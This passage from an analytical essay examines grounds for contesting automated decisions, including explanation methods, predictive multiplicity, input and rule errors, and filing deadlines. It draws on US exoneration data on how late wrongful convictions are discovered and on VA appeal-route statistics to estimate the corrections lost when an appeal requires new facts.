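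- The *epistemically correct decision* follows the best estimate that her true details allow. If *x* stands for those details (income, debts, savings) and *p*(*x*) for the probability that someone with them repays, the bank should lend when *p*(*x*) > τ, where τ is its 50 per cent threshold.
- The *actual decision* follows the model's estimate, *p̂*, and the details on record, *x̃*, either of which may be wrong. The bank lends when *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

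Suppose Weiss would repay, and 62 per cent of people with her details do. The bank should lend by both standards, but its model puts her chance of repaying at 44 per cent, so the bank refuses. Now suppose only 40 per cent of such people repay. The refusal would then be epistemically correct, because the bank would have reasoned well, even though she would have repaid.

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, so the claim that banks should take more risks is a different complaint. Weiss's argument is harder to dismiss because she holds the bank to its own aims. But nobody can observe *y* or *p*(*x*), so she needs indirect evidence that the refusal was wrong.

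### An error somewhere nearby

Software that explains a model's decisions seems a likely source of evidence that one was wrong. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have altered the decision. Using a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model refused an applicant who requested 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. They had chosen an overfitted model for the illustration. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, slightly worse than approving everybody, since 70 per cent of the borrowers were good risks.

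The refusal could still be right, even though it looks absurd that asking for more money should help. If two nearly identical requests deserve the same answer but get different ones, one answer must be a mistake, and it could be the approval. In one of the paper's counterexamples, adapted here to Weiss, the bank judges her on a single savings score between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals the score. For scores below 0.5, the faulty model's estimate is twice the true chance.

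| | Weiss | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Savings score | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True chance of repaying | 20% | 26% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% |
| Epistemically correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Approve |

Weiss can point out that a tiny difference in savings changed the result, which is a real fault in the model. But the fault helped her neighbour, and the bank was right to refuse Weiss.

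*LIME*, another popular method, tries slightly altered inputs and estimates whether each feature pushed the result up or down. Its results can prove even less. Above a score of 0.5, the same faulty model lowers its estimate as savings rise, which is the wrong direction. At 0.6 it estimates an 80 per cent chance when the truth is 60. But the model approves everyone with a score close to 0.6, and those approvals are correct. LIME would therefore expose wrong probabilities even though all the decisions near that score are right.

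A third method, *Anchors*, looks for conditions that almost guarantee a particular result. In the German data, a simpler model refused everyone who had a poor current account and wanted a loan for longer than 31 months. A loan officer might object that good savings should be enough for a long loan. If she is right, the model misjudges applicants who have good savings but also meet the conditions for refusal, though the person complaining may not be one of them. She may also be wrong, since such intuitions often fail. Even the principle that similar people should get the same answer has exceptions, since a bank may properly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old.

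### Enough for a second look

A model's error on a similar case may still be a good reason to review a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate a *triggering standard*, which evidence must meet to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, which it must meet to change the decision. They adopt the triggering standard and require only a serious possibility of error. The borrower who should have asked for 1,382 would probably meet it. A reopening rule that applies the overturn standard at the start requires people to prove that the decision should change before the review that is meant to determine this.

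Some counterfactuals can show that a decision was faulty. If a hiring model would have given a man an interview had he been white, its reliance on race is itself a fault, even if a perfect model would also have rejected him. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections of this kind, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

Huang and Grote doubt that people will often receive the counterfactual they need. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so a company that wants to avoid a challenge can hand over a harmless one. Testing race and sex separately can also miss a model that favours only white men. With five such features, there are 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited access could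 reveal private data or let somebody copy the model.

### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three grounds for reversing a decision. The simplest is an *incorrect input*. Suppose Weiss pays €300 a month towards her debts, but the bank recorded €3,000. If she proves the true figure and the same model approves her, the bank must either lend or admit it doesn't trust its own model. She has no such argument if correcting the mistake leaves the result unchanged. She therefore needs to see the data the bank used and to try corrected values in the model.

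Huang and Grote make a similar point about a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt figure. A counterfactual might happen to reveal the mistake, but showing her the record and asking whether it is correct is easier and more reliable.

*Overruling evidence* is a relevant fact that the model never took into account. For instance, Weiss may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the model considers only past income. Huang and Grote give a medical example in which a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction is plausible because vegan diets often contain little iron. But the man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the model can be wrong about him even if it is right about most vegans. A human judge can consider an unexpected fact like this, whereas Cen and Raghavan point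 out that most models have fixed inputs.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This applies to Weiss's bank because its 50 per cent threshold treats a bad loan and a lost good customer as equally serious. With the extra evidence, a more cautious bank might turn away more good customers, and would benefit through lower losses rather than fewer errors. In practice, Weiss's bank has no model that can weigh her new contract, so somebody has to judge whether it makes her likely enough to repay, and she will have to argue that it does.

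### When equally good models disagree

The remaining ground is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models built from the same data give the same person different decisions. The models can differ because of a random starting point or a technical setting that nobody had a strong reason to choose.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process. All perform about equally well, but 70 refuse Weiss and 30 approve her. Only one answer is epistemically correct. If the bank should approve her, 70 models are wrong, and if it should refuse her, 30 are. At least 30 are therefore wrong in either case:

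chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ min(share saying yes, share saying no) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

The bound assumes that her recorded details are correct, that the bank's own model was a random draw from this process, and that the bank has no good reason to think its model better than the others. To estimate the shares fairly, the bank must draw the 100 models at random and without regard to her case. Even then, the result is approximate. Another 100 models might easily split 75 to 25, and a limited sample tends to understate the bound.

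The bound doesn't show that the refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, the 30 models that approved Weiss are the mistaken ones. The bound would also be 0.30 if 70 models approved her and 30 refused, but she would then have a much better argument, because most of the bank's equally good models would have given her the loan. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) stresses that models can agree and all be wrong, so even a bound of zero doesn't prove that the bank was right.

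Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. It seems to make a stronger case for a new decision than for a reversal, because it shows that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model without showing which result was correct.

### Misapplied rules and software defects

All three grounds concern predictions, but much decision software also applies fixed rules. Two further grounds are therefore necessary.

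The first is a *misapplied rule*. Say the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income before tax. Weiss earns €3,000 before tax and €2,100 after it, and pays €900 a month towards debts. Her ratio is 30 per cent, within the limit. If the software divides by income after tax, it gets 43 per cent and refuses her. Huang and Grote mention a wrong formula for this ratio as a legitimate reason to contest a mortgage refusal.

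The second is a *software defect*, where the program fails to do what its developers intended. For example, it might drop the last page of every scanned bank statement. An official can check for either fault by redoing the calculation or running the same file through corrected software, but Weiss probably can't do this herself.

### Which grounds need new facts

The table sorts these grounds by whether the person must bring facts that were not in the original file.

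| Ground | What can show it | New facts about the person? | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect input, contradicted by the file | Her application form | No | Reversal, if the correction changes the result |
| Incorrect input, consistent with the file | A letter from another lender | Yes | Reversal, if the correction changes the result |
| Overruling evidence | A new job contract | Usually | A fresh judgement, and reversal if the evidence is strong enough |
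| Predictive multiplicity | Other models trained on the same data | No | A fresh decision |
| Misapplied rule | The correct rule and a recalculation | No | Reversal, if the correct rule changes the result |
| Software defect | A run on corrected software | No | Reversal, if the corrected run changes the result |

A strict new-facts rule would allow the letter from another lender and most overruling evidence. It would exclude the other grounds, including the recalculated debt ratio, which takes a minute to check and leaves almost nothing to dispute.

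Some evidence is harder to classify as new or old. If Weiss attached the job contract to her application, it was in the original file, but the model had no field for it and no software or person considered it. The results from the 100 models did not exist when the bank refused her, so a generous official might accept them as new, much as a court might accept an expert's retraction. But they contain no new information about Weiss, and only the bank, or somebody with access to its training data, can produce them.

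### Borderline cases

One objection to using multiplicity as evidence is that it would reopen every borderline case, because any threshold leaves some people just below it, and equally good models will often disagree about them.

The available figures suggest the objection is serious. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. With 500 models, about 48 per cent of people received at least one conflicting prediction. An exhaustive search that found more than two million models raised the share only to 52 per cent.

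*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement between models in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of people. Two models chosen at random gave the same person the same prediction 91 per cent of the time. One reason may be that Singh and Castillo accepted only models that had similar error rates across groups and never raised a person's score for progress in rehabilitation. Even so, reopening a case whenever any model disagreed would affect about 30 per cent of people.

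Reopening a decision may also achieve little in the closest cases. If 70 models estimate Weiss's chance of repaying at 49 per cent and 30 estimate it at 51, the estimates barely differ, and another look at the same data will be little better than tossing a coin. If 70 estimate it at 20 per cent and 30 at 90, the estimates imply very different kinds of borrower, and a person who investigates might find out why. The bound is 0.30 in both situations, so a sensible test would consider how far apart the estimates are as well as how many fall on each side.

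Banerjee and colleagues use a measure of this kind to decide which cases to send to a human expert. It combines how clearly a group of models favours one answer with how stable each model's estimate is when the input changes slightly. In their experiments, using a group of models left far fewer mistakes unchecked than auditing a single model, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert.

A simpler threshold would ignore small minorities. Frohnapfel and colleagues count the people for whom the minority share of models exceeds a chosen threshold, and they recommend human oversight for cases with high conflict. Weiss, at 0.30, would qualify at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.40. The right threshold presumably depends on what is at stake, since Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should be more certain before inflicting a greater harm. One dissenting model in ten might be enough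 to re-examine a prison sentence, while a decision on a small loan might require four.

The effect of any threshold also depends on how the bank trains the alternative models. In a test with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues made half of the cases impossible to predict better than chance. 10,000 models trained on identical data agreed on many of these cases, but 200 models trained on varied samples of the data disagreed on most of them. A bank that wanted few reviews could choose the first method, so the rule would have to specify the training method as well as the threshold.

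Multiplicity also affects people who received a favourable decision. Some of the bank's equally good models would have refused borrowers it approved, and a benefits agency could use the same argument to take back old grants. Limiting this ground to unfavourable decisions would prevent that.

Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between models without waiting for a request. Each prisoner would receive the lowest risk score that any model gives, which they call a "built-in appeal". They tested this on 1,881 people released in 2019. Compared with similar single models, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 per cent, or by roughly 200 people. It also raised the share of reoffenders wrongly rated as unlikely to reoffend from 17 to 31 per cent, or by about 80 people, although the tool now in use misses 84 per cent. Singh and Castillo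 acknowledge this drawback for public safety and recommend considering the approach for punitive decisions. A bank that used the most favourable of 100 models' scores for each applicant would make many more bad loans.

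## How late errors come to light

A ground for reopening helps only if someone discovers the error before the deadline. Palmer has one year to request reopening for any reason and four years to bring new evidence, so her chances depend on how long errors like the one in her case usually take to surface. Agencies do not seem to publish this information for automated decisions. The best long-run data on discovery lag, the time from a wrong decision to its official recognition, come from wrongful convictions in the United States.

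### The National Registry of Exonerations

The National Registry of Exonerations is a public database of people convicted of crimes and officially cleared since 1989. Two law schools launched it in 2012, and the University of California Irvine, the University of Michigan and Michigan State now run it. *A Computational Decision-Tree Approach to Inform Post-Conviction Intake Decisions* (Kostyszyn, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2024) describes its staff as scholars, lawyers and journalists. The staff write a history of each case and code dozens of features, such as the crime and whether DNA evidence helped to clear the person. The Registry had recorded 3,646 exonerations by the end of 2024 and announced its 3,750th case history in a November 2025 post.

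The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* defines an exoneration. An official body must have declared the person innocent, granted a full pardon, acquitted them or dismissed all related charges. It must have done so after evidence of innocence emerged that the trial court had not heard. If the person pleaded guilty, neither they nor the court can have known of the evidence at the time. The evidence does not have to be the official reason for the decision. Registry staff rely on officials' decisions and do not judge innocence themselves.

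Other organisations use different tests for exoneration, and NYU School of Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that the term has no universal definition. Under the Death Penalty Information Center's *For Inclusion on DPI's Innocence List*, for example, a death-row prisoner qualifies if a court overturned the conviction and the prisoner was then acquitted or had all charges dropped, with or without new evidence.

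The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 exonerations for 2024. The people exonerated had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. *Professional exonerators* took part in 93 of the cases (63 per cent). These are either innocence organisations, which represent prisoners for free, or conviction integrity units, teams inside prosecutors' offices that re-examine old cases. The next report lists 97 exonerations for 2025, according to extracts in Levy (2026), *April 14*, a post on a blog about forensic errors.

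Innocence organisations have to ration their help. Kostyszyn and colleagues report that these organisations each receive between 20 and 2,400 requests a year, and that their staff estimate an exoneration takes around seven years. In 2012 the Center on Wrongful Convictions in Chicago was telling prisoners that it could not help anyone with less than ten years left to serve.

### Years to exoneration and years in prison

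Kerry Max Cook was sentenced to death in Texas in 1978. He left prison in 1999 after accepting a plea deal to avoid another trial, and two months later DNA tests pointed to the victim's former lover. The state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in June 2024. That makes his discovery lag 46 years, though he was out of prison for the last 25.

The Registry's "years lost" run from conviction to release, so the average of 13.5 years for 2024 does not measure how long the errors took to come to light. Across the whole database, the National Registry of Exonerations (2021) put the average time in prison at 8 years and 11 months, while its 2022 report put the average time from conviction to exoneration at 11.6 years. Scherr and Normile (2022) found in *False Confessions Predict a Delay Between Release From Incarceration and Official Exoneration* that the gap between release and official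 exoneration tends to be longer for people who had falsely confessed.

The most useful breakdown of the lag, though old, is in *Exonerations in the United States, 1989 – 2012* (Gross and Shaffer, 2012), which analysed the Registry's first 873 cases. The table gives the median number of years from conviction to exoneration for each group.

| Crime | All cases | Without DNA evidence | With DNA evidence | Number of cases |
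|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12.9 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 416 |
| Sexual assault on an adult | 13.3 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 203 |
| Child sex abuse | 8.1 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 102 |
| Robbery | 5.0 | 5.4 | Too few cases | 47 |
| Other violent crimes | 7.7 | 7.5 | Too few cases | 47 |
| Non-violent crimes | 4.0 | 4.0 | Too few cases | 58 |
| All crimes | 10.7 | 7.8 | 14.9 | 873 |

Exonerations took an average of 11.9 years. The quickest took three weeks, because the real robber was caught and confessed. Jerry Pacek's was among the slowest. He was convicted of murder as a boy in 1958 and cleared in 1991, after a retired FBI agent took an interest in his case.

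Gross and Shaffer think the likely reason for the shorter lag in minor cases is that sentences end sooner and people have less incentive to pursue a case after release. Someone who has no proof within a few years probably gives up and never enters the data, so the shorter lag doesn't show that errors in minor cases are easier to find.

The long lag in DNA cases has a different cause. Courts first used DNA to clear convicted people in 1989, so a man convicted in 1975 had to wait at least 14 years for the test. The new technique turned many hidden errors into new-fact errors. The first DNA exonerations often concerned recent convictions, but laboratories now usually test such evidence before trial, which leaves mostly old cases to find. The average lag for DNA exonerations in rape cases rose from 6.9 years in 1989–1993 to 21 years in 2007–2011. The lag for exonerations without DNA also rose,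 from 7.4 to 12.1 years, but Gross and Shaffer are less sure why.

The wait has grown even longer on death row, averaging 38.7 years for people cleared in 2024, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocent Death-Sentenced Prisoners Wait Longer Than Ever for Exoneration*. Only a sixth of death-row exonerations involved DNA, so the ageing of DNA cases cannot be the main reason for the longer wait there.

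Some of the lag depends on who controls the evidence. Dallas County had 36 exonerations in the 2012 data, while Harris County, which includes Houston and has 70 per cent more people, had 12. Gross and Shaffer attribute this mainly to the Dallas crime laboratory, which keeps every biological sample it tests. Legal access to DNA testing also matters. In *DNA Laws and the Pursuit of Racial Justice*, d'Este and Yuchtman (2026) compared states before and after they made testing easier to obtain. They estimate that these laws raised exonerations of Black people serving life sentences for sexual offences by nearly 200 per cent, freeing more than 50 people.

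Sometimes officials already have evidence of an error and do not act on it. Timothy Cole was convicted of rape in Texas in 1986. In 1995 another prisoner wrote to the police and prosecutors confessing to the crime, but nobody followed it up. Cole died in prison in 1999. DNA tests later confirmed the confession, and a court cleared him in 2009, 14 years after the letter.

### Errors provable from the old file

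A jury convicted David Parker of a murder in East St. Louis in 1990. The case rested on three witnesses who, according to the police, had identified him. At the trial, one said he had signed his statement to stop the police from hounding him, another took back his identification, and the third said officers had beaten him until he signed. An appeals court threw the case out in 1992 because that evidence could not support a conviction.

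Parker is not in the Registry because no new evidence had emerged. The appeals judges had read the same record and seen what was wrong with it. For the same reason, Gross and Shaffer left out at least 16 people who were very likely innocent, and they had not searched systematically for such cases.

The Registry's definition works much like a new-facts rule, so it leaves out cases where somebody could have proved the error from the original file alone. This is the most serious limit of the data for anyone studying reopening rules. Some of the recorded convictions probably also involved errors visible in the original file, but the main coding does not separate them. The figures can therefore give some idea of how long Palmer's missing scan might take to turn up, but not of how long it would take somebody to notice the surgeon's opinion on page nine, or how often nobody does.

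The Registry uses this definition to keep out guilty people, since a court can overturn a conviction for weak evidence even if the defendant committed the crime. It also excludes anyone who pleads guilty to a related charge to get out of prison, however strong the evidence of innocence. Gross and Shaffer had files on at least 44 people who might have been exonerated had they not taken such a deal. Barry Jones, who left Arizona's death row in 2023 by pleading guilty to a lesser charge, would also be excluded.

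### Late discoveries missing from recent years

In 2012 Gross and Shaffer described Cook as almost certainly innocent but not exonerated, so their medians did not include his case. He entered the Registry twelve years later, with a lag of 46 years between conviction and exoneration.

Statisticians call this problem *right truncation*. A database contains only the discoveries made before its closing date, so it misses the slowest ones, and it misses more of them for recent decisions. If a court wrongly convicted 100 people in 2020, a list closed in April 2026 would include only those cleared within about six years. Their average lag would look short even if most of the 100 errors took 20 years to surface.

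The Registry's count for 2024 shows the same thing on a small scale. The April 2025 report gave 147 exonerations. A year later the total was 158, because staff had learned of eleven more, so the first count had missed about 7 per cent of the cases now known. If the figure of 97 for 2025 grows in the same proportion, it will reach about 104. The added cases were exonerations that had already happened but that nobody had yet reported to the Registry. Wrong convictions that nobody has yet recognised take far longer to come to light.

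Cases found late can also differ in kind from those found early. An earlier study had listed 340 exonerations for 1989 to 2003, and by 2012 Gross and Shaffer had found another 155 from those years. A third of the additions were for crimes other than homicide and rape, compared with 4 per cent of the original list. The original list consisted mostly of famous cases. Edward Carter spent 35 years in prison for a rape before fingerprints cleared him in 2010. His exoneration led to no news stories or written court opinions, and Gross and Shaffer heard of him only because his lawyer's colleagues worked near their office in Michigan.

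An opposing bias makes lags look longer. The main database includes only people cleared since 1989, so it omits someone convicted in 1975 and cleared in 1980 but includes someone convicted the same year and cleared in 2005. Readers cannot tell from the published medians which of the two biases is larger.

### Estimates of the hidden total

Exonerations are much more common in death-penalty cases, where people search harder for errors. Of the 3,451 people sentenced to death between 1992 and 2006, 31 (0.9 per cent) had been exonerated by 2012. The rate was 0.1 per cent for everyone convicted of homicide in state courts in those years. Gross and Shaffer reason that if both groups contain the same share of innocent people, about nine in ten wrongful convictions in ordinary homicide cases never come to light, or at least never reach the Registry. The missing share would be smaller if death-penalty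 trials produce more errors, which they may.

Even among people sentenced to death, a simple count of exonerations misses some wrongful convictions, because most death sentences are later changed to life sentences, and lawyers and courts then largely stop looking for errors. Samuel Gross, Barbara O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

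Suppose a state sentences 100 people to death. In the first ten years, courts exonerate two and move 40 to life sentences. In the next ten years, they exonerate one of the remaining 58. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 3 per cent. Survival analysis counts people only while they are under threat of execution, so the chance of not being exonerated is 98 per cent in the first decade and 57/58, or 98.3 per cent, in the second. Multiplying the two gives 96.3 per cent, so 3.7 per cent would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row.

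Gross, O'Brien and colleagues studied 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, of whom 117, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated. They estimated that at least 4.1 per cent (margin of error 2.8 to 5.2 per cent) would have been exonerated if all of them had remained under threat of execution for 21 years.

That result assumes that the people who left death row were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues argued that those who left were probably more likely to be innocent, because doubts about guilt make judges and governors more willing to spare a prisoner, and that the estimate is therefore conservative. A few of the exonerated may have been guilty, which would make the true figure lower. The larger dispute is about whether the estimate can be applied to other crimes. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, argued in 2018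 that the rate for American convictions in general is probably between 0.016 and 0.062 per cent. Kostyszyn and colleagues cite a survey of state prisoners, which tried to allow for false claims of innocence, that put the rate at 6 per cent. Because these estimates differ so widely, the 4.1 per cent figure is best applied only to death sentences.

Virginia came closer to a direct check because a laboratory worker in the 1970s and 1980s, Mary Jane Burton, had taped pieces of the swabs and cloth she tested into her case files. After tests on these scraps cleared several men, the governor ordered a trial run on 31 cases, which cleared two more. In 2005 he ordered the state to test the rest, without requiring anyone to request a test or claim innocence.

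In *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (2012), John Roman, Kelly Walsh and colleagues at the Urban Institute analysed the DNA results for 715 homicide and sexual assault convictions from 1973 to 1987. In 5 per cent, the DNA did not come from the convicted person and, in their judgement, supported exoneration. For sexual assault alone, the share was 8 per cent of all convictions, or 15 per cent of those in which the test gave a clear answer. Many samples were too old or too small to give one.

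These figures may be too high, because another man's DNA does not always prove innocence. It may come from a consensual partner or a second attacker, and the researchers worked largely from laboratory files, which contain little about the trial. In 2017, Walsh and other Urban Institute researchers re-examined the cases with more information and estimated a wrongful conviction rate of 11.6 per cent for sexual assault. The files also date from before DNA testing, when courts relied heavily on eyewitnesses, so the rate for recent convictions should be lower. Still, a check that did not depend on complaints found signs of far more errors than exonerations alone would suggest.

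### What a deadline would keep

The effect of a deadline can be expressed with a function, *F*(*T*), the share of eventually discovered errors that somebody finds within *T* years of the decision:

*F*(*T*) = errors found within *T* years ÷ errors ever found

If people eventually discover 200 errors, and 50 of them within four years, *F*(4) is 25 per cent.

The Registry's published reports give medians and averages but not *F*(1) or *F*(4), so these have to be estimated. The prison figures set an upper limit. More than 75 per cent of the first 873 exonerees had spent at least five years in prison, and the Registry lists no one as released after their exoneration. Fewer than 25 per cent can therefore have been cleared within five years, let alone four.

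A smooth curve gives a more specific estimate. The following one, a standard shape for waiting times called a Weibull curve, matches both the median of 10.7 years and the mean of 11.9:

*F*(*T*) = 1 − 2^(−(*T* / 10.7)^1.67)

It gives about 1 per cent for *F*(1) and about 13 per cent for *F*(4). If we draw a separate curve of the same shape for each group in the table of medians and add up the results, we get 2 and 16 per cent.

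A filing deadline is less harsh than it looks from these numbers, because the Registry measures the time until a person is cleared, whereas Palmer only has to file in time. Innocence organisations say a case takes seven years. If every exoneree had the decisive evidence seven years before being cleared, a one-year filing deadline would still allow claims from everyone cleared within eight years, and a four-year deadline from everyone cleared within eleven. This assumption is generous, because much of the seven years is spent finding the evidence.

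| Deadline | Errors kept out of 1,000, if the person must be cleared in time | Errors kept out of 1,000, if the person must file in time and had the evidence seven years before being cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 10 | About 350 |
| Four years | About 130 | About 520 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even on the generous assumption, a four-year limit would exclude nearly half of the errors that people eventually discover. A deadline might also make some people search faster, so that they find a few more errors in time. But the slowest discoveries are not yet in the data, and this right truncation biases the estimate of excluded errors downward.

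*F*(*T*) covers only errors that somebody eventually discovers. If *D* is the share of all wrong decisions that are ever discovered, the share found in time is *D* × *F*(*T*). For non-violent crimes the median lag is four years, so *F*(4) is about 50 per cent, much higher than the figure for murder. But if people ever discover only one in 50 errors in these cases, a four-year deadline leaves 99 in 100 uncorrected.

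### The lag for automated decisions

Errors in automated decisions could surface much sooner than wrongful convictions. An agency that has kept Palmer's file and the program can rerun the case in seconds, without finding a witness or waiting for a new kind of test. The same software fault also recurs across cases, so one claimant who finds a mistake can expose it in thousands of others. An auditor can sample last month's decisions, as Virginia sampled its old files, before any deadline has passed.

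Other differences may lengthen the lag or prevent discovery altogether. People rarely work as hard to restore a lost benefit as they do to free a prisoner, and claimants have nothing like the network of professional exonerators behind most recent exonerations. The closest comparison in the Registry is probably minor crimes, where people tend to find errors early or not at all. Quick technical checks also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. The VA analyst reported the defective death-benefit letters in April 2020, six years before the inspector general's review.

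People convicted of a crime they did not commit usually know from the first day that the verdict is wrong, so most of their wait is for proof and for somebody willing to consider it. Palmer, by contrast, may believe her letter and take years to suspect a mistake, and that time counts toward the four-year limit.

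## How much correction is lost when an appeal needs new facts

A new-facts rule would let Palmer rely on the missing scan but not on page nine. The total number of corrections lost under such a rule depends on how common each kind of error is and how often people with a visible error manage to attach something new.

### A formula for the loss

Let *v* be the share of wrong decisions with a visible error and *n* the share with a new-fact error. The remaining errors are hidden, and no rule can correct them. An *open rule* accepts both old and new evidence, as German law roughly does for social benefits. Under an open rule, a visible error is corrected with probability *rᵥ* and a new-fact error with probability *rₙ*. Both probabilities cover every step from noticing the error to winning the review.

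Under a new-facts rule, people with new-fact errors do as well as before. Someone with a visible error has to attach something new, such as a fresh letter from the surgeon, and then win. If *s* is the chance of doing both, then:

corrections under an open rule = *v* × *rᵥ* + *n* × *rₙ*

corrections under a new-facts rule = *v* × *s* + *n* × *rₙ*

share of corrections lost = *v* × (*rᵥ* − *s*) ÷ (*v* × *rᵥ* + *n* × *rₙ*)

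In an example with invented numbers, 400 of 1,000 wrong decisions contain a visible error, 350 a new-fact error and 250 a hidden one (*v* = 0.4, *n* = 0.35). Under an open rule, reviewers correct 30 per cent of the visible errors and 40 per cent of the new-fact errors, for a total of 120 + 140 = 260 corrections. Under a new-facts rule, they correct only 10 per cent of the visible errors, so the total falls to 40 + 140 = 180. That is 80 fewer corrections, a drop of 31 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

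| Assumption changed | Corrections, open rule | Corrections, new-facts rule | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 180 | 31% |
| Nobody gets round the rule (*s* = 0) | 260 | 140 | 46% |
| Most people get round it (*s* = 0.25) | 260 | 240 | 8% |
| More errors are visible (*v* = 0.6, *n* = 0.15) | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| Fewer errors are visible (*v* = 0.2, *n* = 0.55) | 280 | 240 | 14% |
| Reviewers catch more visible errors (*rᵥ* = 0.6) | 380 | 180 | 53% |

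The last row may look odd. Better reviewers make the new-facts rule more costly, because it now blocks corrections that they would have made.

The rule might raise *rₙ*, because reviewers who no longer reread old files would have more time for new evidence. In the first example, their success with new-fact errors would have to rise from 40 to 63 per cent to make up for the 80 lost corrections.

The formula can also be written as a product:

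share lost = (share of corrections that concern visible errors) × (share of those that the rule blocks)

In the example, 120 of the 260 corrections, or 46 per cent, concern visible errors. The rule blocks two-thirds of these, so the loss is again 31 per cent of all corrections. This version is more practical because it doesn't require knowing how many wrong decisions exist. An agency could use its records of successful reviews to estimate what share of corrections concern visible errors.

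### Two routes for veterans

VA comes close to publishing such records because it runs a new-evidence route alongside a closed-record route. *VA Can Strengthen Appeals Processing and Tracking by Improving Caseflow Program Management* (2025), an audit by VA's inspector general, describes the choices veterans have had since February 2019. A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a *higher-level review* by a senior employee, appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, or file a *supplemental claim*, which requires new and relevant evidence.

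A higher-level review is a closed-record review, in which the reviewer decides the claim afresh using only the evidence VA had the first time. The veteran may still argue, in writing or in a phone call, that VA misread that evidence, according to *Navigating the AMA Review System* (2025), a National Veterans Legal Services Program training guide for people who represent veterans.

Veterans have one year to request a higher-level review. They can file a supplemental claim with new evidence at any time, but after the first year VA normally pays only from the date of the new filing. A veteran who has no new evidence after the first year must prove a clear and unmistakable error, which few can do.

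In *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (2026), Bradley Hennings, a lawyer and former judge at the Board, compiled the results from VA's published reports. His figures below are for the financial year that ended in September 2025.

| Route | Decided | Granted | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim (new evidence) | 685,669 | 330,209 | 48% |
| Higher-level review (closed record) | 283,975 | 68,853 | 24% |

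Together the two routes produced 399,062 grants, about 17 per cent of them without new evidence. In earlier years the share ranged from 9 to 17 per cent. Since 2019, roughly 200,000 higher-level reviews have ended in a grant.

If VA abolished higher-level reviews and none of the veterans who win through them found another way to win, veterans would lose about 17 per cent of the grants from these two routes. That is a first estimate of the loss from a rule requiring new facts, but it could be too high or too low.

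### Problems with the 17 per cent

The estimate leaves out files that a higher-level reviewer sends back for more work. In one case, a veteran blamed his skin cancer on radiation exposure in service. The reviewer saw from the file that VA had never asked for the federal records that might confirm this, and sent the claim back so that staff could get them. Correcting the mistake took new facts, which VA found. Under a strict new-facts rule, the veteran would have had to find them himself.

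VA closes such a higher-level review and opens a supplemental claim in its place. In the 2021 financial year this happened to 27,348 claims, or 22 per cent of all higher-level reviews, according to VA OIG's *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act Decision Reviews* (2023). Any grant that followed counted as a success for the new-evidence route.

More recent figures conflict. The National Veterans Legal Services Program reports that in the first eleven months of the 2025 financial year VA granted 12 per cent of higher-level reviews outright and returned another 34 per cent. That is half the grant rate that Hennings gives. The difference may be due to definitions, since he notes that VA's published rate does not separate returned files from outright grants. It could also arise because, according to VA's notes from 2021, the category containing higher-level reviews also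 included grants by the Board.

The next table shows how much this matters. Two of its rows assume that returned claims succeed as often as other supplemental claims.

| Assumption about higher-level reviews | Share of grants that began without new evidence |
|---|---|
| 12% granted, returned files ignored | 9% |
| 24% granted, returned files ignored | 17% |
| 12% granted, and 48% of returned files later succeed | 22% |
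| 24% granted, and 48% of returned files later succeed | 29% |

The last row counts some cases twice if the 24 per cent already includes returned files. VA could settle this by publishing what happens to returned files, but it told the VA OIG that its analysts could not reliably link reviews to the claims that followed.

Veterans also choose their route, and their choice doesn't always match the type of error. Hennings advises using a higher-level review when the evidence is already in the file, but a supplemental claim when in doubt, because the reviewer can then deal with both kinds of problem. Veterans who follow this advice will use the new-evidence route for some visible errors, so the 17 per cent is too low. But some who won higher-level reviews could have won a supplemental claim with a doctor's letter instead. Veterans can try one route after the other, so the same person may appear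 in both rows.

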